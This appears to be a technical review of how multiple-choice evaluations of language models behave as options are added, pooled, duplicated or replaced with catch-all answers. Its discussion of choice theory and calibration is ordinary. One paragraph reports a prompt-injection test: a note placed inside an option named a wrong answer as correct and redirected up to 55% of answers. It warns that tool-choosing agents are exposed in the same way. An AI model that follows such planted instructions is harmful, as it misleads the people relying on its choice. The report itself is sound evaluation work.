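Guessing explains almost none of this, and the choice of distractors explains much more. When Lee and Son used only simpler correct sentences as distractors, keeping the errors and list lengths the same, Gemini 3 Pro still scored 99.0% at 100 options and EXAONE scored 71.4%.

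Lee and Son conclude that high scores on short lists can overstate a model's competence. A simpler explanation fits at least some of the results. Suppose a model always recognises the faulty sentence but also has a 1% chance of mistaking any given correct sentence for a faulty one, and picks at random among the sentences it suspects. With four options, it is right 98.5% of the time. With a hundred, it has 99 chances of a false alarm, and its accuracy is 63%. This fall is larger than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, even though the model uses no shortcut on the short list and judges each sentence just as well on the long one. Correcting for chance barely changes the size of the fall, because the model never guesses blindly.

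The last column of the table shows two patterns of error. The two Gemini models and A.X-4.0 spread their answers over the list much as the correct answers were, though A.X-4.0 leaned slightly towards later positions. Their mistakes seem to come mainly from confusing one sentence with another. HyperCLOVAX-Think put more than 60% of its answers in the first ten positions.

A preference for early positions does not lower overall accuracy when a model guesses blindly and the key's position is random. But HyperCLOVAX-Think's accuracy also fell by six to seven points for each tenth of the list that the key moved down. Blind guessing among the first ten options would produce a drop of only about half a point per tenth, so the model was evidently much better at recognising an error near the top of the list than further down.

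Longer lists also make longer prompts. Lee and Son added irrelevant text to the prompts, making even the four-option ones about as long as an ordinary hundred-option prompt. The pattern of results stayed much the same. HyperCLOVAX-Think was an exception. Adding English text to a list of simpler sentences lowered its accuracy at 100 options by as much as 48 points.

With a thousand draws per sentence, the averages are precise for these 30 errors but not for Korean spelling in general. If the 30 sentences are treated as a sample of Korean spelling errors, the 95% interval for HyperCLOVAX-Think's chance-corrected accuracy at 100 options is 11% to 30%.

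### Hundreds of options

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of tasks and longer lists of options. On a medical diagnosis task, GPT-5.4 was right 98.5% of the time with 5 options, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. Three smaller open models scored 9% or less with 640. Accuracy fell less on HotpotQA, where models had to pick out the relevant passage. Qwen3 30B went from 99.3% with 5 options to 91.2% with 160, but Phi-4-mini went from 88.0% to 28.7%.

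Lin and colleagues also tried adding up to about 7,500 tokens of irrelevant text, which lowered accuracy by at most 8.5 points and sometimes raised it. This control is weaker than it looks, because the text repeated a short notice that it was irrelevant, and the diagnosis prompts with 160 options exceeded 18,000 tokens. Better evidence comes from classifying scientific papers, where accuracy still declined even though 160 options took up only about 1,400 tokens.

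When the lists grew, the log-probability of the key's number fell sharply while the scores of the distractors stayed fairly stable. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the model loses confidence in the right answer and that stronger competition is not the main cause. The inference is doubtful. Probabilities have to add up to one, so the key's probability falls whenever the new options receive any of it. The strongest distractor in a long list is also the best of a larger field, which can keep its score up even if each individual distractor loses probability. A model whose underlying judgement of every option stayed the same could produce the same pattern. (Whether the odds between existing options really do stay the same is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

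The models again favoured early positions. When given 160 possible diagnoses, the three open models chose from the first fifth of the list between 46% and 81% of the time. The preference persisted when Lin and colleagues numbered the options in reverse, so it depended on an option's position rather than its number.

Two methods recovered some of the lost accuracy. One split the list into small groups, had the model pick the best option from each, and repeated this with the winners until one option remained. The other combined the model's answers over several shuffled orders of the list. Each raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by roughly 20 points at 160 options, on both the diagnosis task and HotpotQA. Accuracy measured in a single pass through a long list can therefore understate a model's knowledge.

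### Pooling the options of several questions

Someone usually has to write the extra wrong options for a long list. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) instead takes them from other questions about the same passage. In its method, answer pooling, the model reads a passage, several questions about it and one shuffled list of all the questions' options. It then assigns a different option to each question.

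Pooling the options from five questions with four options each gives 20 options. When the questions are separate, the chance of guessing all five correctly is one in 4⁵ = 1,024. With the pool, there are 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 ways to assign a different option to each question, so the chance is one in 1,860,480. The chance of guessing any single question correctly falls from 25% to 5%.

Eltahir and colleagues converted eight benchmarks to pooled options and tested 18 models, with extended reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Every model did worse with pooled options. On QuALITY, which asks about long articles, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3% and Qwen2.5 7B from 70.4% to 46.7%. The lower chance of guessing correctly would account for 1.2 points of Gemini's drop and 7.9 points of Qwen's. On MMLU-Pro, where three questions made a pool of 30 options, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell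 only from 89.8% to 88.6%.

Eltahir and colleagues call the difference between the two scores "elimination credit". They reason that a model which recognises the right answer will find it in either list, so a model that loses points with the pooled list must have been getting them by eliminating the few wrong options written for that question. The name is a little unfair, since ruling out a wrong answer often takes knowledge of the subject. Pooling also adds new opportunities for error, as the hundred-sentence lists did.

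A control experiment shows that the length of the list isn't what makes pooling hard. Eltahir and colleagues kept the questions, the keys and the size of the pool but replaced every distractor with a correct answer from an unrelated group. These are the average accuracies:

| Format | QuALITY, five models | MMMU-Pro, seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions | 75.8% | 39.5% |
| Pooled options | 59.6% | 27.7% |
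| Pool with unrelated distractors | 84.2% | 79.8% |

MMMU-Pro has ten-option questions about images, and its pools contained 30 options each. On both benchmarks, questions were easier with the longer list of options that included unrelated distractors than in their original form, even though the chance level was much lower. Chance level is therefore a poor guide to how hard a question is.

Pooling more questions quickly reduces the share of groups with every answer right, which Eltahir and colleagues present as a way to keep a benchmark hard as models improve. For Qwen3 32B on QuALITY, the share fell from 34.8% with three questions per group to 9.0% with six. But getting six questions right is harder than getting three right in any format. In groups of three, the model answered 69.5% of individual questions correctly. If that accuracy stayed constant and errors were independent, it would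 get every answer right in 34% of groups of three and 11% of groups of six. Its accuracy per question fell only to 63.9% in groups of six.

### Longer lists and calibration

Adding wrong options usually lowers a model's measured accuracy, but it can make the model look better calibrated. Kissling and colleagues took facts with 60 possible answers each and computed confidence, accuracy and calibration error for random subsets of the answers. Confidence and accuracy both fell as the number of options increased. In text-generating models with fewer than a billion parameters, confidence fell faster than accuracy, so the gap narrowed and calibration error dropped.

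The effect was weaker in larger models and in masked models, which fill in blanks in a sentence. For some of these, including Qwen3.5 4B, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, which increased the calibration error. The error levelled off beyond 15 to 20 options. Kissling and colleagues therefore recommend using a fairly large number of wrong options to measure confidence.

Kissling and colleagues scored each answer as a separate statement, so adding options changed the model's confidence only by increasing the sum that the softmax function divides by. Suppose the leading statement is six times as likely as each of the others. The model's confidence is then 6/9, or 0.67, with four options and 6/25, or 0.24, with twenty. If its accuracy falls from 40% to 20% with the added options, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 27 points to 4. The model's likelihoods are the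 same in both cases, so the lower calibration error doesn't mean that the model has become better at estimating its own accuracy.

If someone uses a model to choose among four answers, the relevant calibration error is the one measured with four options, even if it would shrink with a longer list. The figure at 20 options is therefore not the model's "true" calibration.

Comparing calibration on datasets with different numbers of options is misleading. With N options, the selected one has a probability of at least 1/N, so confidence cannot go below 25% with four options but can go as low as 1.7% with 60. The same overconfident model may have a large calibration error with four options and a small one with 60 because its probability is spread over more answers.

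Kissling and colleagues encountered this problem with two collections of factual statements. FACTOR has four options per question, while BEAR has 60 for some kinds of fact and an average of 6.5 for the others. Calibration errors were much higher on FACTOR. When the researchers cut BEAR's 60-option questions to five options, the difference largely disappeared. GPT-2 Large then had an accuracy of 49.0% and a calibration error of 0.33 on BEAR, and OPT 6.7B had 49.3% and 0.323 on FACTOR.

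These two models of similar accuracy had similar calibration errors once the option counts were nearly equal. Accuracy has to be similar for this comparison because more accurate models tended to have lower calibration error. Because the models are different, the match doesn't show that either would be equally well calibrated on both datasets.

### When the added option is also right

All these comparisons assume that the added options are wrong. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) shows how easily this assumption can fail. Bayram took 12,000 Turkish exam questions with five options each and added five more options to each question, copied from other questions on the same subject. A language model chose the new options from a list of candidates. It was told to avoid options that would also be correct, but it had to choose five even if all the candidates were poor.

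A wrong option borrowed from another question may be correct for the new one. For example, the question "Which of these is not a noble gas?" might have "nitrogen" as its correct answer and helium, neon, argon and krypton as distractors. If the test's designer adds "sodium" from another chemistry question, sodium is also correct, but a model that chooses it gets no credit.

GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, answered 981 of the questions in both versions. Its accuracy fell from 93.7% with five options to 83.1% with ten, a drop of 10.6 points, compared with the 0.8 points predicted by the know-or-guess calculation. The model answered 115 questions correctly with five options but incorrectly with ten, and in 102 of these it chose a borrowed option. Another 11 questions changed from incorrect to correct.

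The loss was concentrated in questions with negative wording, such as "which is not" or "except", as the noble gas example would suggest. On the 250 such questions identified by a keyword search, accuracy fell by 24.4 points, from 88.4% to 64.0%, and 64 of the 66 newly wrong answers were borrowed options. On the other 731 questions, accuracy fell by 5.9 points.

Bayram also shuffled the options, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the borrowed ones. Shuffling is unlikely to explain much of a 10-point fall, because Ku found that it made almost no difference for strong reasoning models. However, Ku tested different questions and models.

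Two native Turkish speakers reviewed 200 of the ten-option questions. The first judged both the original key and a borrowed option defensible in 43 questions. The second did so in 15 and left another 25 unresolved. Weighted to represent all 12,000 questions, the counts of 43 and 15 correspond to 15.6% and 6.3%. A model that always selected a defensible answer, but chose evenly when there were two, would lose half of that, or about 3 to 8 points of accuracy.

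The review gives only a rough idea of the problem. Neither reviewer was an expert in all the subjects, Bayram corrected the second set of records partly by consulting the first, and it is unclear whether the reviewers used AI tools. Bayram therefore doesn't recommend using the ten-option scores to rank models.

Distractors written for a particular question can also turn out to be correct. Experts reviewing MMLU-Pro removed 1,953 supposedly wrong options from the questions taken from MMLU because they were correct. In the pooling experiment, Eltahir and colleagues asked three models to look for options that answered more than one question. On QuALITY, 7.5% of questions were flagged by at least two models. Excluding every group with a flagged question raised the share of groups that Gemini 3.6 Flash got entirely right from 52.0% to 56.2%.

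Bayram proposes adding fewer options to a question, or dropping the question, when five certainly wrong options can't be found. For negatively worded questions, this means checking that each new option belongs to the named category. The noble gas question, for example, could take "xenon" as a sixth option, but not "sodium".

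## Whether an added option changes the odds between the others

A longer list can lower a model's confidence without changing the odds between the original options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a weight of 9 and each wrong option a weight of 1, and an option's probability is its weight divided by the total. With three wrong options, the correct one has a probability of 9/12, or 0.75. With nine, its probability is 9/18, or 0.50. The odds of the correct option against any one wrong option are 9 to 1 in both cases.

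This formula goes back to R. Duncan Luce's 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*. Under Luce's choice axiom, the probability of choosing an option from a full set equals the probability of choosing any option from a subset that contains it, multiplied by the probability of choosing that option when only the subset is available. In the example, the original four options have 12/18 of the weight in the ten-option list, and 12/18 × 0.75 = 0.50, as the axiom requires.

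The ratio of two options' probabilities is therefore the same in every list that contains both, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Luce also proved the converse, that if no probability is zero and the ratios never change, a single set of weights explains all the probabilities. Any one option can have a weight of 1, and every other option's weight then equals its odds against that one.

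In cloze scoring, the model scores each option without seeing the others, and softmax makes each option's probability proportional to exp(s), where s is its score. Adding an option therefore doesn't change the odds between the others, so independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) holds automatically. When the prompt lists the options, an added option can change every score, so whether IIA holds has to be tested.

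An added option can lower a model's confidence in an answer without violating the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), as long as the odds between the original options stay the same. Researchers usually measure a change in those odds as a change in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, in units called nats. Odds of 9 to 1 are 2.20 nats. A shift of 0.20 nats multiplies the odds by 1.22, and a shift of 0.69 doubles them.

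### When the new option is a copy

The economist Gérard Debreu published a counterexample to Luce's axiom in 1960. Suppose options A and B each have a probability of 0.5, and someone adds an exact copy of A. Under the axiom, the odds between A and B must stay even. The copy has the same weight as A, so each of the three options gets one third, and B loses probability to an option that adds nothing new. If A and its copy instead split A's original probability, they would get 0.25 each and B would keep its 0.5. But the odds of A against B would then change from 1:1 to 1:2, which the axiom forbids.

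Transport economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem. A commuter who is equally likely to drive or take the red bus shouldn't become more likely to travel by bus just because the company paints half its buses blue.

No rule can satisfy both demands, so an evaluator has to say which one applies to which kind of added option. In the earlier question about Earth's core, the model gave iron 0.60 and magma 0.25. "Granite" would be a new answer, and it is reasonable to ask that the odds of iron against magma stay at 2.4 to 1. "Molten rock" would be magma under another name. If it took the same weight as magma, iron's probability would fall to 0.48. If the two shared one weight, iron would stay at 0.60 and each of them would get 0.125. Here the total for the two names is what should stay the same, and a tester who checked only the odds of iron against "magma" would record a violation where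 there was none. (Narrower categories that divide up an answer are a separate case, which a later section covers.)

### Adding one option to a dedicated classifier

The most careful test of the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) was run on Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns only a probability for each option. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) registered their hypotheses and analysis before making about 300,000 calls to Jev. The tasks were to identify what a customer's message was about, using two sets of labels, and to classify news stories by topic.

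For each of 2,500 texts, they paired the correct label with the wrong label that Jev ranked as most plausible. They then added a third option and measured how much the odds between the original two changed. The table gives the results in nats for the two sets of customer messages.

| Added option | Typical size of the shift | Average shift towards the key |
|---|---|---|
| Label from an unrelated field | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 |
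| Random label from the same set | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 |
| Label similar to the key | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 |
| Label similar to the wrong answer | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong answer | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 |

Jev often returns slightly different probabilities for identical calls, which would look like a shift even if the odds were stable. Rajput and colleagues therefore ran every list twice and subtracted the average squared difference between the repeats from the squared shift. The table shows the typical sizes that remained. They also averaged over both orders of the original two options.

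Every kind of added option changed the odds between the original two, including the unrelated label, which received at most 0.1% of the probability. These results cover the roughly one quarter of questions on which Jev gave each original option at least 5%. Rounding could contribute to the shifts, because Jev reports probabilities in steps of 0.01, and at 5% a single step changes the log-odds by about 0.2. But the shifts were about as large when the wrong answer had at least 10%, so rounding is probably not the main cause.

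A shift of 0.3 nats would move a probability of 0.70 to 0.63 or 0.76. That matters for a program that acts only above a fixed confidence threshold, but a shift of this size seldom changes the answer. On the banking questions, adding an option other than a paraphrase changed the top choice 5% to 6% of the time, while repeating the same call changed it 1% of the time. Accuracy stayed between 85% and 86%.

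The paraphrase is a practical version of Debreu's copy, and Jev's response fell between the two rules. Adding the paraphrase lowered the key's average probability from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas equal weights for the wrong answer and its paraphrase would have lowered it to about 0.49. The small drop is close to what would happen if duplicates shared one weight, but the two wordings split their probability unevenly, with 0.236 for the original and 0.124 for the paraphrase.

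The position of the added option also mattered. Adding a paraphrase produced a shift towards the key of 0.36 nats when the paraphrase was last in the list and 0.57 nats when it was first. An experiment that always puts the new option last can therefore understate the effect of adding an option at an arbitrary position.

### Longer lists

Rajput and colleagues also padded the list to 255 options. With unrelated labels, the typical shift in log-odds grew from 0.26 nats at four options to 0.68 at 32 and 1.02 at 255. With labels drawn from the same field as far as possible, it reached 0.80. A shift of one nat would move a probability of 0.70 to 0.46 or 0.86. The unrelated labels also shifted the odds against the correct answer on average and lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 81.4%. Adding up to 128 unrelated questions to the same call, however, changed the correct answer's average probability by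 less than 0.001, so the effect came only from options added to the question itself.

Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, ran a similar test on Laya, a small open model of the same kind as Jev. For each question, they shuffled the distractors once, then added them one at a time and tracked the odds between the key and the first distractor as the list grew to as many as 12 options.

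Part of the change in Laya's reported odds comes from its "temperature", a number that Laya divides its scores by before applying the softmax. For the original model, the temperature is 1.91 with two options and 1.00 with six to ten. On questions about support tickets, the average gap between the scores of the key and the first distractor was 5.3 with two options and 6.0 with ten. After the division, these gaps correspond to odds of 16 to 1 and about 400 to 1. If the temperature had stayed at 1.91, the odds would have risen only to 23 to 1.

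Khan and colleagues therefore compared the scores before the division. The gap still grew in every combination of model and question set, by 0.24 to 0.54 nats per doubling of the list for the original model. For a version they had trained further it grew by 0.80 to 2.07, but that version divides its scores by 5, so the change in its reported log-odds was only 0.16 to 0.41. They had predicted that the original model's gap would shrink. Added options helped the key against a given distractor, whereas unrelated padding hurt it in the Jev study, so the direction of the effect doesn't seem to generalise. (The rival was a random distractor for Laya and the strongest one for Jev, and a language model wrote and labelled Laya's test messages.)

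Another test measured how well Laya's results on two-option questions predicted its results on longer lists. Under IIA, the key should come first in a long list exactly when it beats each distractor one on one. With 12 or 24 options, the share of lists in which the key won every pairing was within five percentage points of Laya's actual accuracy, but the two results matched on only 78% to 94% of individual lists. The probabilities calculated from the pairs differed from the key's actual probability by 9 to 23 percentage points on average. For Laya, IIA therefore predicts overall accuracy fairly well but predicts the probabilities poorly.

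Khan and colleagues also fitted a formula for accuracy in which the log-odds of a right answer fall by 0.68 to 0.88 for each unit increase in ln(K − 1), where K is the number of options. If IIA held and all distractors were equally strong, the log-odds would fall by exactly 1. But distractors of unequal strength can also make the fall smaller, so this result is weaker evidence against IIA than the direct measurement of the odds.

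### General language models

Jev and Laya are specialised classifiers, so their behaviour may not carry over to general language models. In *Prism-1*, Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two general models, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 12B, on 9,100 multiple-choice decisions with shuffled options. They then tested both by reading the probability each model gave to each option letter.

Adding one option borrowed from another question changed which original option had the highest probability on 2.7% of questions for Qwen and 3.3% for Gemma. With the new option excluded and the other probabilities rescaled, about four percentage points of probability moved among the original options. Some of this change is the order effect described earlier, because the new option was inserted at a random position and shifted the letters and positions of the options after it.

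Teng and colleagues also tested the worst case by trying ten different additions to each question. At least one of the ten moved the answer from one original option to another on about 12% of questions for both models. The figure for Jev was 10.9%, but its answer also changed 5.1% of the time between identical copies of a question. For Mercury Decide, another commercial decision model, the figures were 16.0% and 1.5%.

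An added option can also contain an instruction. When Teng and colleagues inserted a note naming a wrong option as the correct one, the note redirected 3% to 55% of answers to that option, depending on the model and how its answer was read. A note like this can affect a software agent that chooses among tools described by outsiders.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used questions with no answer key. Twelve general models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, chose between two investment portfolios described by expected return and risk. The researchers then added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either. There is no good reason to choose the third portfolio, and its presence is no reason to favour one of the other two.

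They scored each comparison as 2/(1 + r), where r is the factor by which the odds between the original portfolios changed, in either direction. A score of 1 means the odds stayed the same, and 0.5 means they tripled or fell to a third. Average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, equivalent to a 15-fold change, to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, equivalent to a change of about 17%. GPT-4o averaged 0.301 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet 0.503.

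These consistency scores also depend on how strong a model's preferences are, so they don't rank the models by consistency alone. Gemma's scores for the options respond almost forty times as strongly to a difference in value as Llama's, so its odds are more extreme to begin with. A 15-fold change in odds, from 3,000 to 1 to 200 to 1, would almost never alter a choice. When Buchanan and Foster trained Llama to have the same preferences at three different strengths, its consistency score fell from 0.948 at the weakest to 0.496 at the strongest. A model with weak preferences can therefore score well because its odds are less extreme to begin with.

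Sampling error also lowers the scores of the OpenAI and Anthropic models, whose probabilities the researchers had to estimate from repeated answers. With 50 answers to each version of an evenly balanced choice, a model whose odds never changed would score about 0.84. Sampling error alone therefore can't explain GPT-4o's score of 0.301, although the error grows as the odds become more lopsided. For the seven open models, the probabilities were exact, and the violations persisted under two other wordings of the prompt.

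Buchanan and Foster suggest that sensitivity to position causes much of the problem, because models that treated two identical portfolios differently also tended to violate IIA. However, the two scores correlate only weakly across their twelve models (about 0.24). Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, had the lowest possible score for treating identical portfolios alike but still scored 0.802 for IIA.

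*Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) gives an example in which an option is removed rather than added. It describes work with LaMDA and PaLM, two Google language models from 2022, on the survey question of how important family is in one's life. With "not at all important" among the answers, a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Without it, the model might give them 75% and 15%, although the removed answer had received hardly any probability.

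The odds between the two remaining answers would have gone from 12:1 to 5:1. Under IIA, no remaining answer can lose probability when the list gets shorter, yet "very important" lost nine points. Johnson offers the numbers as an illustration and doesn't report how often such changes occurred. Dividing fixed likelihoods by a new total would leave the odds at 12:1, so either the likelihoods or a later correction must have changed.

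For comparison with Jev, Rajput and colleagues tested a general model, Qwen3.5 4B, without any additional training. They listed the options in its prompt and measured the probability of each label's text. Adding an option typically shifted the model's odds between the others by 0.70 to 1.10 nats, far more than it shifted Jev's. But the model chose correctly on only 54.9% of these two-option questions, so most of the odds that shifted were close to guesses.

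### Scoring every option on its own

A model can satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) by design if the options cannot influence one another. In Prism-1, Teng and colleagues' proposed method, the model reads the text and the question once, then reads each option in a separate block with access to the question but not to the other options. Every block starts at the same position, so the options have no order. At the end of each block, the model gives a probability p that the option is correct, and the option's score is ln(p / (1 − p)).

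Applying the softmax to these scores gives each option a weight of p / (1 − p). If three options have values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their weights are 9, 1 and 1/9, and their probabilities are 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01. Treating the three judgements as independent and then conditioning on exactly one option being correct gives the same result.

With Prism-1, an added option can still be chosen, but it cannot change the odds between the others, and a note inside it cannot redirect the answer to another option. Prism-1 was slightly less accurate overall than models trained on the same data to choose a letter. Across five sets of questions, it scored 79.5% with Gemma and 78.0% with Qwen, compared with 80.4% and 77.9% for those models. On one set with no counterpart in the training data, it scored about four points lower than they did.

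Prism-1 loses the ability to compare options. Teng and colleagues note that this makes it a poor fit for questions such as which item is the odd one out, where the answer depends on the rest of the list. It also can't recognise duplicates. A copy of an option gets the same score as the original and lowers the probability of every other option by the same proportion, which is the result Debreu objected to.

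The method also needs training. Rajput and colleagues tried a similar method with Jev, asking a separate yes/no question about each option. Adding options then changed the ratios between the yes-probabilities by less than 0.02 nats, but picking the option with the highest yes-probability was 8.7 points less accurate than asking Jev to choose from the list. With 128 options, accuracy was 69.3% using separate questions and 84.9% using the list. Prism-1 probably avoids most of this loss because its training compares the options' scores, even though the model never sees the options together.

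Stable odds don't guarantee stable accuracy on long lists either. Kev-4B, a small open model that scores options separately, had nearly constant odds in the same study. But on the questions that were difficult for Jev, Kev's accuracy fell from 74.7% with two options to 57.8% with 255, while Jev's fell from 72.9% to 62.7%. A few of the 253 additional labels may score higher than the key by mistake, much like the false alarms in the lists of a hundred Korean sentences. Rajput and colleagues instead attribute the drop to every distractor taking its own share of the probability, but this is less likely because sharing out probability can't change which option comes first.

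### Discounting the duplicates

*Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (Ahmmed and Tuhin, 2026) uses the opposite design, which requires that copying an option leave every other option's probability unchanged and that the copies split the original's probability equally. The method estimates how many near-duplicates each option has, counting the option itself, from the similarity of the model's internal representations, and divides the option's weight by that number. In Debreu's example, A and its copy each have a weight of 1/2 and B has a weight of 1, which gives probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

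In one example, Laya had to categorize a question about the interest rate and annual fee on a credit card. It gave the correct category, an inquiry about card terms, a probability of 0.91, and a category for finding cash machines 0.03. After the researchers added five paraphrases of the cash machine category, the probability of the correct category fell to 0.17, and the six versions of the wrong category together received 0.82.

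Ahmmed and Tuhin blame such failures partly on the softmax, because it obeys IIA and so lets duplicates take probability from the correct answer. But that effect explains little of this case. If the original scores had stayed the same and each paraphrase had scored the same as the cash machine category, the correct answer would still have had a probability of 0.79. Instead, the probability of the original cash machine option rose from 0.03 to 0.58. This reversed the odds between two of the original options, which violates IIA rather than following from it.

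The discount worked better on a small Qwen model that scores options separately. It raised accuracy from 63% to 87% with three paraphrases of a distractor, and from 57% to 74% with five. The paraphrases that beat the correct answer must have scored higher than the distractor's original wording, since an exact copy would score no higher than the original and couldn't overtake a correct answer that was ahead. The discount pushed many of these paraphrases back below the correct answer.

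Five paraphrases lowered Laya's accuracy from 88% to 56%. In 32 of 100 questions, a paraphrase overtook a key that had been ahead, and the discount alone corrected none of them. Laya reads all the options together, and its representation of the key had become so similar to those of the paraphrases that the method counted more near-duplicates for the key than for the paraphrases. Ahmmed and Tuhin had to train Laya to process the options separately, along with a new component for detecting duplicates, to bring accuracy back up to 74%.

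The discount gives up the independence of irrelevant alternatives and depends on a judgement about what counts as a duplicate. By default, the method treats two options as partly duplicated if their similarity is at least 0.50. The average similarity was 0.93 for paraphrases and 0.46 for options with different meanings, so the threshold is close to the average for options that aren't duplicates. Good distractors often differ from the correct answer by only a word or two, so the method could penalise the correct answer and its closest distractors for being similar.

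Even with a perfect duplicate detector, the discount can make a worse option rank first when the best option is duplicated. Suppose A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4. If someone copies A, the discount gives A and its copy 0.3 each and leaves B at 0.4, so B becomes the most probable option. Under IIA, A and its copy would each have 0.375 and B would have 0.25, so A would still rank above B. A program that uses the discount therefore has to add up the probabilities of duplicates before it picks an answer.

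### Asking again with fewer options

If irrelevant options distort a model's choice, removing them might improve it. Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025) use a model's first answer to decide which options to drop, then ask the question again (*Monty Hall and Optimized Conformal Prediction to Improve Decision-Making with LLMs*). Their method uses conformal prediction, which sets a cutoff using questions with known answers, so that the correct option passes about 95% of the time. If at least two options pass but not all do, they ask the model again with only the options that passed.

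They compare this to the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show host opens a door with a goat behind it and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. The host knows where the prize is, but a model that prunes options by its own probabilities has no such knowledge. The option it originally ranked highest always remains if any option does. Under IIA, the odds between that option and the others that remain would also stay the same, so the second answer would always match the first, as it would with Prism-1.

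Vishwakarma and colleagues found that asking a model again with a pruned list of options was generally more accurate than asking once. They tested Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Phi-3, general models from 2024, on MMLU, on a test of choosing software tools, and on a set of questions about common misconceptions. When the pruning used the model's own scores, any gain in accuracy depended on a change in the odds between the remaining options.

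Removing options may not explain the whole change, because pruning also gives the remaining options new letters and positions. In one illustration, options C and D become A and B. A control that moved the options without removing any would help separate the two effects. The gains were also larger when the pruning scores came from a small network trained on questions with known answers. That network can add information that the model's own probabilities lack, so the gains from using it aren't a clean test of IIA.

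The pruning cutoff also excludes the correct answer on up to about 5% of questions, and a second attempt can't recover it. Khan and colleagues found that a shortlist did not reliably help Laya. Lin and colleagues obtained a large gain by narrowing a list in rounds, but their list had 160 options, so there were far more distractors to remove.

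## Options that say "none of the above" or "I don't know"

The meaning of a catch-all option such as "none of the above" depends on the other answers listed, while "I don't know" makes no claim about the answer. Studies often report the two together, and some don't separate questions where the catch-all is correct from those where it is wrong.

| Change | Options | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Add a wrong catch-all | basalt, iron, magma, quartz, none of the above | iron |
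| Replace the key with a catch-all | basalt, none of the above, magma, quartz | none of the above |
| Add an abstention option | basalt, iron, magma, quartz, I don't know | depends on confidence and on the cost of an error |

In the original list, the model's 0.60 for iron was the probability of iron assuming that one of the four listed answers is right. If the model also assigns a 10% chance to some other answer, such as nickel, then adding "none of the above" gives that option 0.10 and shrinks the others by a tenth. Iron falls to 0.54 and magma to 0.225, so the odds of iron against magma are still 2.4 to 1.

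When the catch-all replaces iron, it covers both iron and nickel, so its probability should be 0.54 + 0.10 = 0.64, while magma stays at 0.225. A model with consistent probabilities will therefore choose the catch-all whenever it would have chosen the key. Replacing the key can't lower such a model's accuracy, but real models lose a lot of accuracy.

Removing iron without adding a catch-all raises magma's probability to 0.25/0.40, or 0.625, because the three remaining probabilities have to add up to one. That is more than iron had. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, found that confidence barely changed when the correct answer was removed, and interpreted this as overconfidence. Rescaling the remaining probabilities could explain some of this result, but it can't explain why the models gave "None of the above" a probability close to zero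 when it was listed and correct.

### An early result from Anthropic

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested whether models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters could judge each option on its own or only rank the options against one another. They replaced the last option of every question with "none of the above". This mixes two of the changes in the table, because "none of the above" was correct only where it replaced the correct answer, which is about a quarter of questions if the correct answers are evenly spread across positions.

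Accuracy on MMLU fell considerably, and the probabilities for the last option became much less well calibrated. Even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and putting 5 or 20 worked examples in the prompt didn't help.

The largest model did much better when the prompt gave one proposed answer and asked whether it was true or false. Its probabilities were then well calibrated, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Apparently it could judge individual answers but couldn't properly use a "none of the above" option.

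### Replacing every key, in English and Spanish

In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct answer to every question with "None of the other answers". They used 13,346 questions from MMLU and 950 from a Spanish university entrance exam that had never been public. Professional translators had put the MMLU questions into Spanish and the exam questions into English. The table gives the accuracy of six of the models before and after the replacement.

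| Model | MMLU, English | MMLU, Spanish | Entrance exam, English | Entrance exam, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% → 65% | 86% → 60% | 92% → 77% | 93% → 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% → 60% | 72% → 44% | 60% → 54% | 77% → 65% |
| GPT-4o | 84% → 58% | 82% → 56% | 85% → 69% | 84% → 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% → 40% | 85% → 43% | 87% → 53% | 89% → 62% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% → 9% | 60% → 8% | 72% → 14% | 68% → 10% |
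| Leniachat-Gemma-2B | 32% → 3% | 30% → 3% | 40% → 3% | 37% → 5% |

Sánchez Salido and colleagues express the losses as a share of the original accuracy. The smallest loss was 10%, for DeepSeek, and the largest was 92.5%, for the smallest model, both on the English entrance exam. DeepSeek's loss was small partly because its original accuracy on the English exam was low, 17 points below its accuracy on the Spanish one. After the replacement, o3-mini still scored 23 points higher than DeepSeek.

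GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% is far below the 25% that blind guessing would give on four options, so the model must have been biased against the catch-all. The catch-all is also the right answer to every question in this test, so a model that always picked it would score 100% without reading the questions. A fair test has to include questions on which the catch-all is wrong.

### The comparison with students

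In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on MMLU, replacing either a wrong option or the correct answer with "None of the above". Accuracy stayed close to the original when it replaced a wrong option. When it replaced the correct answer, most models lost 30% to 50% of their accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%.

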